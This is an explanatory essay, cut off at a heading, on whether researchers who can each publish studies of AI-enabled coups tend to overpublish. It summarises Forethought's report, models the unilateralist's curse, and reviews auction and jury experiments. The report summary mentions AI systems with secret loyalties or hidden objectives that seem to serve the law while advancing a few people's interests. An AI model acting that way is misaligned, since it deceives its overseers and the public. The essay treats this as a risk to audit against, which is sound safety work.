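# The unilateralist's curse in publishing analyses of AI-enabled power concentration

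## What is published about AI and the concentration of power, and who decides

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a harmful step too often when each well-meaning member can decide alone to take it. The member with the most favourable view of the step then decides for everyone. Suppose six friends are planning a surprise party, and each considers whether the guest of honour would rather know beforehand. Five think she wouldn't and keep quiet, but the sixth thinks she would and tells her, which spoils the surprise for all six.

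Researchers who study how artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate political power are in a similar position when they decide what to publish. A power-concentration analysis is a published study of how AI could let a small group gain or keep extreme political power, and how to prevent it. Its authors want to alert the people who could stop such a group, but it may also give ideas to someone who wants to lead one. This kind of risk, where spreading true information could cause harm, is called an information hazard. The term is familiar to people who work on biological risks and on AI safety. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, compiled a digest of the main writings on information hazards before launching its own projects.

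Any author can post an analysis of AI-enabled power concentration online without permission, so the researcher most confident that publication is safe may end up deciding for everyone. Almost nobody has written about this problem, the unilateralist's curse, in this field. Claims about it rest mainly on a formal model and on experience in other areas of research where knowledge can do harm.

### The April 2025 report

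The main example of such an analysis is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research organisation in Oxford. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson described Forethought as an aspiring successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the long-run future in very broad terms.

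The three authors assessed the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to stage a coup, including in established democracies. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes state power by relying on advanced AI instead of human supporters. The authors had in mind systems that were far more capable than those of early 2025 and would surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They acknowledged broad disagreement about when, or whether, such systems would arrive, and noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought five to ten years plausible.

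Their argument starts from an old limit on rulers. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and any of these people can refuse to cooperate. AI that does their work removes that limit. From there the authors derive three risk factors:

- Institutions could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to a single leader.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties, so that they appear to serve the law and the public while advancing the interests of a few people.
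- A handful of executives or officials could gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI capabilities.

The risk is higher if one AI project is far ahead of its competitors, but the authors think it is serious even when several companies are equally advanced.

Much of the report concerns prevention. The authors ask AI developers to write rules against assisting coups into their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave, and to have independent groups test whether models follow them. They also want developers to audit models for hidden objectives, maintain security that holds against their own senior executives, and give several independent parties information about capabilities and access to them. They recommend that governments require these measures in purchase contracts or by law, build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and buy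 military AI from more than one provider. They advise against merging AI development into one central project unless other risks make that necessary. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they believe countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them began at once.

*Extreme power concentration* covers more than coups. It also discusses wealth so great that its owners could bypass governments, and the loss of ordinary people's ability to understand events and act together. The profile was published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which problems to work on. Hadshar wrote both this profile and the fullest public discussion of how such research could do harm. This suggests she knows the field well, but it also means that the two documents are not independent judgments.

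### Why researchers publish, and how publicity could backfire

The case for publication is that nearly all the safeguards depend on people outside the small circle of researchers. Legislators will not require audits for a danger they have never heard of. Davidson, speaking to AXRP, urged staff at AI companies to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, but they can hardly do that without knowing that secret loyalties are possible. He also expected public knowledge to change what customers demand. A government that knows an AI system could have a hidden allegiance will want strong assurances before buying one for its armed forces, which gives companies a commercial reason to build systems that even their critics can trust.

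Researchers at Forethought argue that almost everyone would abhor a coup by a small group, including most of the people with the power to prevent it, so a broad consensus could let powerful actors keep one another in check. That consensus requires people to see the danger in time, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar doubted that they would by default. She expected little transparency about who has the best models or what deals powerful actors are making, and thought that even well-placed people might struggle to tell ordinary collusion from a permanent loss of power.

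80,000 Hours, however, raises a general worry that as more people notice the risk, more people who seek power will notice it too. Its profile describes three ways that efforts to reduce the risk, including publicity, could backfire.

Publicity could rouse opposition, because people who stand to gain from concentrated power would learn which safeguards are in their way and could organise against them. Davidson raised a related concern when he spoke to 80,000 Hours before the report came out. He said that raising awareness is "unambiguously good" for some causes, but he did not count this as one of them because the subject could become polarised. Hadshar said in her own interview that a safeguard loses the broad coalition it needs if people come to see it as left-wing or right-wing.

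Publicity could also give power-seekers ideas. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that, as a non-technical person, she was unlikely to notice a technical route that the head of an AI company had missed. She thought she was more likely to notice something new to a head of state in a country with little AI, and said that this kind of information deserved more worry. On her account, the hazard of a passage depends on who is likely to read it, so an author has to guess what those readers know as well as what they intend.

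The remaining danger is that a warning could start a scramble for power. If powerful people believe their rivals are trying to consolidate power, each has a reason to move first, even if the warning is inaccurate.

Cutting technical detail reduces the danger of giving people ideas, but does little to prevent opposition or a scramble for power, which a vague and alarming article could set off as easily as a precise one. Those depend more on tone and prominence. The profile gives some advice on choosing safer projects and milder wording, and for now it recommends that most people keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly.

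80,000 Hours cites no instance in which a publication had any of these three effects, so the worries remain reasoned conjectures by people who know the field. They are still hard to dismiss, because Forethought's April 2025 report names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and it addresses its recommendations to AI developers and governments, where those people work. The report also suggests that leaders might contemplate seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. It offers this as a reason to put safeguards in place early, but it is also a reason for caution about publishing, since a publication could draw attention to an opportunity before anyone has closed it.

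### Who decides

Few people make these choices. 80,000 Hours knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to reduce the risk, fewer of them full-time. As of September 2025 it knew of one public grant round, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. Besides Forethought, its profile lists five organisations that have done such research or have an interest in it: Redwood Research, the Institute for Law & AI, Apollo Research, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. Several relevant authors belong to none of them.

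The field is also young. In Davidson's interview with 80,000 Hours, the host, Rob Wiblin, mentioned "two or three" people then working on AI-enabled power grabs, and Davidson said that Finnveden, who had worked on the topic longest, had done so full-time for less than a year. A 2026 forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* (Mythos is an Anthropic AI model), still described the topic as underexplored and called Forethought's account the most comprehensive to date.

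These researchers mostly publish without a journal editor, on institutes' own sites, discussion forums and preprint servers, and in podcasts and newsletters. The April 2025 report followed this pattern. Davidson discussed its main ideas on a podcast before it was finished and said he would share the paper widely once it was out. Forethought's version is dated 15 April. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) announced the report the next day on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and a newsletter edition, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, carried its summary. That August, Davidson told AXRP that he posts "basically all" of his research on LessWrong, another forum, because many of the people who care about these issues read it.

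Before releasing the Forethought report, the authors sought comments and criticisms from 38 people they thank by name in the acknowledgements, "and many other reviewers". The 38 include Erica De Bruin, Taeko Hiroi and Robert Kaufman, political scientists whose work on coups and democratic decline the report cites. The acknowledgements do not indicate whether anyone asked the reviewers if the report should be published or which parts to leave out, or that any reviewer could have stopped it. Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research while employed at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, but the report states that its views are not those of Open Philanthropy or the reviewers.

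There is no known public account of a separate check for information hazards, though one may have taken place privately, since the authors were plainly aware of the problem. They recommend that AI companies publish redacted versions of their own assessments of coup risk, and share information with a range of trusted parties where full publicity would enable misuse. Davidson later told AXRP that talking explicitly about coups helps people think clearly but is often not the most useful framing, because it sounds extreme and seems to accuse individuals. In many settings he preferred "system integrity", meaning that an AI system does what its makers say it does and nobody has tampered with it.

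Hadshar described one such decision in more detail to 80,000 Hours. She said her profile began as an article on AI-enabled coups. She widened it to extreme power concentration partly because she had come to care more about other routes to the same outcome, but also in significant part because "coups" seemed likelier to provoke a political fight. She advised others to get plenty of feedback on such questions, and added that "boring is good". She chose this more restrained framing although she had put her name to a report with "coups" in its title, and she did not suggest that any committee or editor had required the change.

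Several people can each publish an analysis without knowing whether it will do more good than harm, and no one appears to have the authority to stop the others. But there is no documented case of one group withholding a power-concentration analysis as too dangerous and another group releasing it. The lack of cases is hard to interpret, because a group that shelves a study for safety reasons has good reason to keep quiet about it, and a few dozen people working for a short time may not have had many occasions to disagree. Unless such a case comes to light, the claim that the unilateralist's curse operates in this field is an inference from the conditions under which its members publish.

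## How separate well-meant decisions lead to too much publication

That inference rests on a model by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) of situations in which several people could each take the same step alone. Their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, opens with an invented case about publication. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Their discovery could help people develop defences or build weapons. Most of the group think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

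Nobody has measured the model's quantities for research on power concentration. The percentages in this section follow from assumed numbers, so they illustrate how the mechanism works but don't estimate how often it has operated.

### The model

Suppose N people each have the same power-concentration analysis ready to publish. Publication has a true value, V*, which is the good it does minus the harm. V* is the same whoever publishes.

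Nobody knows V*, and even its sign can be hard to guess. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) gives two examples from another field in which a public stand against a danger backfired. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan learned that they considered such weapons useful and began its own programme. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme too.

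Each of the N people forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, d. The errors are independent of one another. In the basic model, everyone is a naive publisher, meaning that they publish whenever their own estimate is positive, without inferring anything from the others' silence.

If V* is negative, a naive publisher goes wrong when the error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means that d must be greater than −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. The chance that any one person publishes a harmful analysis is then

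p = 1 − F(−V*)

The analysis stays private only if all N people hold back. Since their errors are independent, the chance of that is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one person publishes is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For their calculations, Bostrom and his co-authors assume that errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation is the typical size of an error, and V* is measured in the same unit. About two thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. An analysis with V* = −1 thus does net harm about as large as the typical error in judging it. At V* = −2 the harm is twice as large, and fewer people will mistake it for a benefit.

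With V* = −1, a lone author publishes only if their error is greater than 1, which has a 15.9% chance of happening. With two authors, the chance that both hold back is 0.841 × 0.841, or 0.708, so the chance that at least one publishes rises to 29.2%. The table gives the chance that at least one author publishes a harmful analysis.

| People able to publish | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
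| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 49.9% |

At V* = −1, the chance of release reaches 49.9% with only four people. (Bostrom and his co-authors put it just above 50%, but their formula gives the lower figure.) Thirty people is roughly the "few dozen people" 80,000 Hours counted in the field, though it is unlikely that all of them would have the same analysis.

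More harmful works are less likely to be released, but they do more damage if they are. The expected loss is the chance of release multiplied by the size of the harm. For five people, it falls from 0.58 units at V* = −1 to 0.22 at V* = −2. For thirty people, it is about one unit in both cases, because the chance of release halves while the harm doubles. The obvious badness of a work therefore protects a large group much less than a small one.

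Better judgment makes release less likely. If researchers could halve their typical error, an analysis at −1 would move to −2, because its harm would now equal two typical errors. The chance that at least one of five people releases it would fall from 57.8% to 10.9%, but among thirty people it would still be about one half. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove, in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, that the chance approaches certainty as the number of people grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the work is so harmful that even the largest possible error could not make it seem worth publishing.

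These figures give the chance that a harmful analysis will be published, which differs from the share of published analyses that are harmful. Suppose one analysis in ten has a value of −1 and the rest have a value of +1. About 6% of published analyses will be harmful if five people can publish each one, compared with about 2% if only one person can.

Letting five people decide separately also has an advantage, which is that beneficial work is rarely withheld. In the model, a lone author would wrongly withhold a beneficial analysis worth +1 in 15.9% of cases, whereas all five would withhold it only about once in 10,000. However, the same freedom to publish also leads to the release of harmful work.

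### Why good intentions and fair judgment do not prevent it

Everyone in the model wants the same thing, and they disagree only because they don't know V*. The hydrogen bomb provides a historical example of how such a disagreement can look in practice. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the bomb's mechanism, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced it together and published it. They believed that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending it justified the help it might give to countries that wanted the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether the staff were wrong to publish. Like researchers who warn about AI-enabled coups, the staff wanted the public to be able to check a small and powerful group.

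Selfishness can also lead to bad publications. An author may want attention, or may overestimate what a paper will do for their career. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. A field made up only of selfless researchers would still face the curse.

Too much can be published even when the researchers are neither reckless nor unduly hopeful. In the model, their errors are as likely to be too gloomy as too favourable, but the group still leans towards publication because any one person can publish and the others' caution cannot stop it. If researchers also tend to be optimistic, harmful work becomes more likely to appear, even when there is only one possible author. A general tendency to pessimism makes it less likely, but only up to a point. If everyone judged an analysis one unit too harshly, a work at −1 would have the same chance of release as one at −2 in the table, which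 is still 49.9% for thirty people.

The result requires people to act on their own estimates without adjusting them. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post, accepts the mathematics but objects that informal discussions often omit this condition. People who allow for the curse would require a higher estimate before they publish.

Some writers apply the term "unilateralist's curse" to competition. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, uses it for a race between AI developers in which those who most fear a catastrophe, and who least trust their rivals' safeguards, have the strongest incentive to race ahead. The 2016 model involves no rivalry, and the curse would arise in it even if the N people had never heard of one another. A published warning might set off a similar race among people who want power, but in the model that would be one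 of the harms included in V*.

### Why the highest estimate decides

When several people judge the same thing independently, their errors tend to cancel out. If a single estimate has a typical error of 1 unit, the average of five has a typical error of only 0.45 units. But if each person can publish alone, publication depends on the most favourable estimate, which with five people lies on average about 1.2 units above the truth. With thirty people, the average is more accurate, but the most favourable estimate typically lies about 2 units above the truth.

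The same effect occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described it in 1971. When several companies bid for the right to drill in the same place, each relies on its own experts' estimate of how much oil is there. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and its estimate tends to be too high.

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes an experiment that Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran with business students in Boston. In 48 auctions, students submitted sealed bids for jars of coins or other small objects, each worth $8, without knowing the value. Their average estimate was too low, at $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. The model predicts a similar result for publication. Even if researchers are too pessimistic on average about the value of publishing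 an analysis, one of them may still overestimate it and publish when they shouldn't.

Larger groups can make matters worse. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, which Thaler also describes, bidders in groups of three to five typically made a profit. Those in groups of six or seven lost an average of 88 cents per auction, when they could have expected to earn $4.68 by allowing for the winner's curse. This was partly because people bid more aggressively against more competitors, when they should have bid more cautiously. In a related experiment, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts as part of their work, did no better than students. These experiments tested bidding, so they are only indirect evidence about researchers deciding whether to publish, but they suggest that neither intelligence nor professional experience reliably protects people from the mistake.

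Winning an auction should worry a bidder because it gives her information about the object's value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), explains this with two bidders whose estimates are equally reliable. If one wins, she learns that the other's estimate was lower, so the object is probably worth less than she thought. A researcher who is about to publish something that others have chosen to withhold is in the same position. Unlike a bidder who overpays and bears the loss herself, however, a researcher who is wrong to publish may harm everyone.

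The same independent judgments can serve a group well if it combines them. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed this in 1785 for groups that choose between two options by majority vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem assumes that each member judges independently and has the same chance, above one half, of being right. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. The votes are like tosses of a coin weighted towards the right answer, where more tosses make it more likely that most will land on that side.

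Five researchers who consider an analysis at V* = −1 meet Condorcet's conditions, since each has an 84.1% chance of correctly judging it harmful. If they decided by majority vote, they would release it only 3.1% of the time. If any one of them could release it alone, it would be released 57.8% of the time. Their knowledge and motives are the same in both cases, and only the decision rule differs. Both figures assume that the researchers' errors are independent, which is unlikely if they read the same sources and talk to one another.

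### When nobody can take it back

The curse is less severe when people can reverse a decision, but someone still has to spend time and money undoing the mistake, and people who disagree may keep undoing one another's work. When a step is irreversible, a single misjudgment permanently decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so before him. He expected the rabbits to do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

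Publication is close to irreversible, because an author can delete a post but not the copies others have made or what readers remember. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) warns that a single well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release a dangerous technical detail. The article omits citations from one of its paragraphs because each new link to a hazard makes it easier to find. One team of biologists decided for everyone when it synthesised the horsepox virus and published its genome, though others might have refrained for biosecurity reasons (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, *It Only Takes One*, 2024).

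Anyone in the group can later reconsider a decision not to publish, but in the model each person decides only once. If five people reconsidered an analysis after a year and formed entirely fresh judgments, this would be equivalent to ten people deciding once, and the chance of release at V* = −1 would rise from 57.8% to 82.2%. A person's second opinion usually resembles the first, so the real increase would be smaller, but the chance of release would still grow over time.

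Irreversibility matters less where someone else will catch the mistake. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument of the 2016 paper but thinks society already limits the problem in many areas. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria molecule that may have side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of drug development exist largely to find such dangers. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he thinks future AI fits all three. Research on AI-enabled coups lacks the safeguard in his malaria example, because an analysis posted online reaches its readers without further testing.

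### The veto problem and the principle of conformity

Requiring everyone's consent reverses the curse and creates the veto problem. Any one person can block publication, so the most pessimistic member of the group decides and too little gets published. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he has to stay. They also mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, sometimes perhaps because it sincerely believes the resolution would do harm.

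The same arithmetic applies in reverse when everyone must approve an analysis. If five people must approve one whose true value is +1, and each has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is 57.8%. A harmful analysis with a true value of −1 would get through only about once in 10,000 times. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how many analyses are harmful and how much the useful ones would have achieved. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that secrecy can also do damage, because it weakens the response to emergencies and leaves well-intentioned people less able to counter a threat. Blocking a useful warning about AI-enabled coups could do similar damage.

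Bostrom and his co-authors therefore propose a "principle of conformity", which applies to both publishing and blocking. People who care about the common good and can act alone should become less ready to do so, until the group as a whole is no longer expected to act too often. Where each person holds a veto, they should likewise become less ready to use it. The principle does not require silence whenever someone objects, since a group that never published anything contested would publish too little. The paper describes three ways to follow the principle. People can deliberate together before anyone decides, correct their own estimates to allow for the curse, or keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act.

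## What changes when researchers allow for the curse

A researcher can begin to correct for the curse without consulting anyone. If someone else will publish the analysis anyway, holding back achieves nothing, so her choice matters only if everyone else stays silent. If the others have considered the same analysis, their silence suggests that they think less of it than she does. She should therefore ask whether publishing would still look worthwhile if she knew that everyone else had decided against it.

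Careful bidders allow for the winner's curse in the same way, by bidding less than they otherwise would. Economists call this bid shading.

### How much more cautious to be

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much researchers should raise their threshold for publishing in a simple case. They assume that the true values of analyses follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so an unexamined analysis is as likely to do harm as good. Each person's estimate has an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. A lone author should then publish whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people can publish, each person's threshold should rise to 0.54, and if four can, to 1.

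Suppose one of two people estimates the value of publishing an analysis at 0.3. Based on that estimate alone, the expected true value is about 0.15, because under these assumptions half of any estimate is, on average, error. But if the other person's estimate was below 0.54, the expected value drops to about −0.1, and the first person should not publish the analysis.

With four people, the higher bar cuts the chance that at least one releases a harmful analysis (true value −1) from 49.9% to 8.8%. But it also raises the chance that all four withhold a beneficial one (true value +1) from less than 0.1% to 6.3%.

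The calculation requires everyone to know how true values and errors vary, how many others could publish, and that those others use the same threshold. If one of the two people is a naive publisher, who would publish on any positive estimate, the other should require an estimate of about 0.84 instead of 0.54, because the naive publisher's silence is stronger evidence against publishing. However cautious she is, her naive colleague would still publish an analysis whose true value is −1 in 15.9% of cases.

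The thresholds also depend on the assumption that the average analysis is neither good nor bad. The thresholds would be lower in a field where most analyses do good. Nobody has estimated the average value of analyses of power concentration, so the figures of 0.54 and 1 illustrate the adjustment but can't serve as a rule for authors.

Bostrom and his co-authors also consider a more ambitious remedy. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. Such people would all reach the same view of a publication, and the curse would disappear. But real researchers start from different beliefs and may not know one another's honest conclusions. The threshold method works without communication. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that people can often use it, though, because human powers of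 calculation are limited and the value of a real decision seldom comes as a single number.

### What careful researchers do when they cannot confer

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* examines what happens when everyone reasons about the decisive case and knows that the others do too. It adapts Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1998 model of juries that must be unanimous to convict.

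In this version, a paper is either good or harmful, with equal probability. Each person privately receives a signal, a favourable or unfavourable impression of the paper, and each signal has the same chance of being right. Everyone cares only about the outcome and decides without knowing what the others have chosen. The post's aim is to find an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

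Suppose first that all of them are naive and publish whenever their signal is favourable. Take 15 people whose signals are right 75% of the time. A favourable signal makes it three times as likely that the paper is good, and an unfavourable one makes it three times as likely that it is harmful. One person has a favourable signal and considers the decisive case. Since the other 14 would publish on a favourable signal, their silence means that all 14 signals were unfavourable. Her own signal cancels one of these, which leaves 13. The odds that the paper is harmful are then 3 multiplied by itself 13 times, or about 1.6 million to one. In general, if n people have signals that are right with probability p, the chance that the paper is good in the decisive case is

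1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

With three or more people this is below one half, so someone who expects the others to be naive should not publish, even when her own signal is favourable. It is therefore not an equilibrium for everyone to publish naively.

Everyone always staying silent is not an equilibrium either. If the other 14 would keep quiet whatever they thought, their silence carries no information. She then has only her own signal, which gives the paper a 75% chance of being good, so she should publish, and the others can reason in the same way.

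The solution in which everyone follows the same strategy lies between the two. People with an unfavourable signal stay silent, and people with a favourable one publish with some probability, x. That probability has to make the others' silence just informative enough to cancel out one favourable signal. A colleague stays silent about a good paper with probability 1 − 0.75x and about a harmful one with probability 1 − 0.25x. For 15 people who will publish if the paper is more likely good than harmful, x must satisfy

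3 × ((1 − 0.75x) / (1 − 0.25x))^14 = 1

The 3 represents the person's own favourable signal, and the rest represents the silence of 14 colleagues. The solution is x = 0.145, so a person with a favourable signal publishes about 15% of the time.

Researchers in the model randomise whether to publish because it allows only two signals, so they can't tell a strong favourable impression from a weak one. When impressions vary in strength, as in the 2016 paper, researchers can instead use a threshold and publish only if their estimate is unusually favourable.

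The table compares this solution with other ways of deciding. The last column assumes that good and harmful papers are equally common.

| Who decides | Harmful paper appears | Good paper goes unpublished | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Any of 15 naive publishers | 98.7% | almost never | 49.3% |
| Any of 15 who allow for the curse | 43% | 18% | 30% |
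| A majority vote of the 15 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Allowing for the curse more than halves the chance that a harmful paper appears. Even so, 15 careful people who cannot confer make more mistakes than any one of them would as the sole decision-maker. A majority vote does far better, which is consistent with Condorcet's theorem.

If everyone is careful, adding more people makes little difference to the chance that a harmful paper appears, which is about 44% with three people and settles near 42% in a very large group. With naive publishers, that chance approaches certainty as the group grows.

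When researchers allow for the curse, the decision to publish depends more on the stakes. If releasing a harmful paper is twice as bad as withholding a good one, people should publish only when the chance that the paper is good exceeds two thirds. With 15 people, a harmful paper then appears about 19% of the time, but a good one goes unpublished about 52% of the time. If the possible benefit is much larger than the possible harm, naive publishing can still be the right strategy, at least in a small group with unreliable signals. With three people whose signals are 60% accurate, a paper still has a 40% chance of being good in the decisive case, which may be enough to justify publishing an important warning. Researchers who disagree about publishing a study of AI-enabled coups may therefore agree about how likely it is to do harm, but disagree about how bad that harm would be compared with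 the loss of a useful warning.

### When individuals need to make the correction

If Armstrong is right that society often limits the curse already, individuals need not always reason this carefully. Besides drug development, he considers cooling the earth by putting sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Most cities could afford to do this, so the model suggests that one of them eventually will. He thinks this very unlikely, because governments usually settle such matters through long negotiations where they share information and their estimates of the benefits.

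Some institutions make use of people's errors. Entrepreneurs often pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, and the doubters are usually right. The curse gives each entrepreneur good reason to expect failure, but a market economy still benefits from having many people try.

Armstrong expects less protection in the case of rare disasters. His example is research that altered flu viruses and could have caused a catastrophe if the viruses had escaped or terrorists had used the methods. The scientists defended their work by pointing to internal reviews and reviews by researchers with similar priorities. Those safeguards had developed for ordinary research, and Armstrong sees no reason to think they suited work with a small chance of enormous loss. Rare disasters also leave little data, so people's assessments depend heavily on theory and differ widely, which makes the curse more severe.

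AI-enabled coups raise the same difficulty, since there are no past cases to use in estimating a publication's effect. In the 2016 model, wider disagreement means larger errors. If the typical error doubled, the chance that at least one of five naive publishers releases an analysis with a true value of −1 would rise from 57.8% to 84.2%. Armstrong writes that a large technology company with a risky innovation may still be right to go ahead, but it shouldn't rely on its own first judgment.

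### Whether people make the correction in practice

Jury experiments provide some encouraging evidence. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, any juror can force an acquittal alone, just as any researcher can publish alone. A naive juror votes to acquit whenever her information points to innocence. A strategic juror notices that her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. Their votes would suggest that the defendant is guilty, so she may vote to convict against her own information.

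Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested this in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* with groups of three and six people who faced an equivalent decision. Under the unanimity rule, many did vote to convict when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes better than it explained group decisions. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* describes later experiments with larger juries and a stricter standard of proof. Jurors again voted strategically, though generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts.

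People do worse in a game about buying a company, which also requires them to work out what they could infer from an event before it happens. In *Same Process, Different Outcomes* (Casari, Zhang and Jackson, 2015), students at Purdue University bid for a company without knowing its value. A computer played the seller and accepted any bid at least equal to the company's value to the seller, and the company was worth 50% more to the buyer.

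In the easy version, the company's value to the seller was 38, 60, 90, 130 or 240 tokens, with equal probability. The seller accepts a bid of 90 only if the value is 38, 60 or 90. Those three values average 62.7, which makes the company worth an average of 94 to the buyer. A buyer who instead averages all five values gets 111.6, which would make the company worth 167.4 and a bid of 90 seem like a bargain. A bid of 90 actually earns an average of 2.4 tokens per round, and the best bid, 60, earns 5.4. In the hard version there were 100 possible values, from 21 to 120. The best bid was 42, and any bid above 63 lost money on average.

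All the students played six rounds alone. Some then continued alone for 20 more rounds, while others played those rounds in groups of three that discussed each bid and had to agree on it. The table shows how often they bid at or near the best amount, and how often they made bids that would lose money on average.

| Version and bidder | Best bids, first 6 rounds | Best bids, last 8 rounds | Losing bids, first 6 rounds | Losing bids, last 8 rounds |
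|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, alone throughout | 35.6% | 35.4% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Easy, later in groups | 30.6% | 51.9% | 18.3% | 10.6% |
| Hard, alone throughout | 15.6% | 22.5% | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Hard, later in groups | 22.2% | 17.5% | 64.4% | 48.8% |

Students who played alone did not improve significantly in either version, although they learned the company's true value after every round. Groups improved significantly in the easy version. In the hard version, which only ten groups played, the differences between their first and last rounds could have been due to chance.

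Discussion helped less than it could have because groups tended to settle on the middle proposal, even when one member had found the best bid. In the hard version, about 53% of groups should have contained someone who could find a good bid, but groups made good bids only 13% of the time. A researcher who understands the decisive case might likewise fail to persuade colleagues who don't.

Casari and colleagues also reviewed nine earlier studies of the game and found that the mistake persisted in all of them, even when experimenters paid for good performance, gave hints or recruited unusually analytical people. Experienced firms may do better. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational bidding by firms in US federal auctions. But firms can learn from the profits and losses on earlier bids, while an author who publishes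 a warning about AI-enabled coups may never find out whether it did more good than harm.

The most relevant evidence comes from Lewis and colleagues, who tested the unilateralist's curse directly in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. In some, they gave realistic scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers. In others, members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information.

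People often acted when their own information made action look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes held back when action looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. The second reduced this problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

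Baldava's *Unilateralist* (2025) uses a computer simulation of one of the games, which helps to explain why group size matters. A group must open one of two boxes, only one of which contains a prize. It opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member receives a private clue and the probability that the clue is right. In a simulated group of three playing for one cent, members typically insist on B once they are about 76% sure, which is close to the best threshold of roughly 75%. Members of a group of thirty also act at about 76%, although they should wait until they are about 95% sure. Raising the prize to a dollar adds about four percentage points to the threshold in both groups, which makes the group of three slightly too cautious but leaves the group of thirty far too ready to act.

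The simulation only approximates the original data, and dollars are a poor stand-in for the consequences of a coup. Still, the results suggest that the need for extra caution depends heavily on how many researchers have the same analysis. Two or three who know how much is at stake may already be cautious enough, and a further correction could lead them to withhold useful work. If thirty could each publish it, ordinary caution would probably be far from enough. A researcher working alone may not know how many others have the same analysis.

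## How well the model fits research on power concentration

A researcher who knew how many others had the same analysis would still not know how cautious to be, because the calculations also assume that people err independently, that they all want the same outcome, that it makes no difference who publishes, and that each person makes one yes-or-no decision. Research on power concentration departs from all four assumptions. Some of the departures weaken the curse and others strengthen it. The figures below again use assumed numbers.

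### Shared errors

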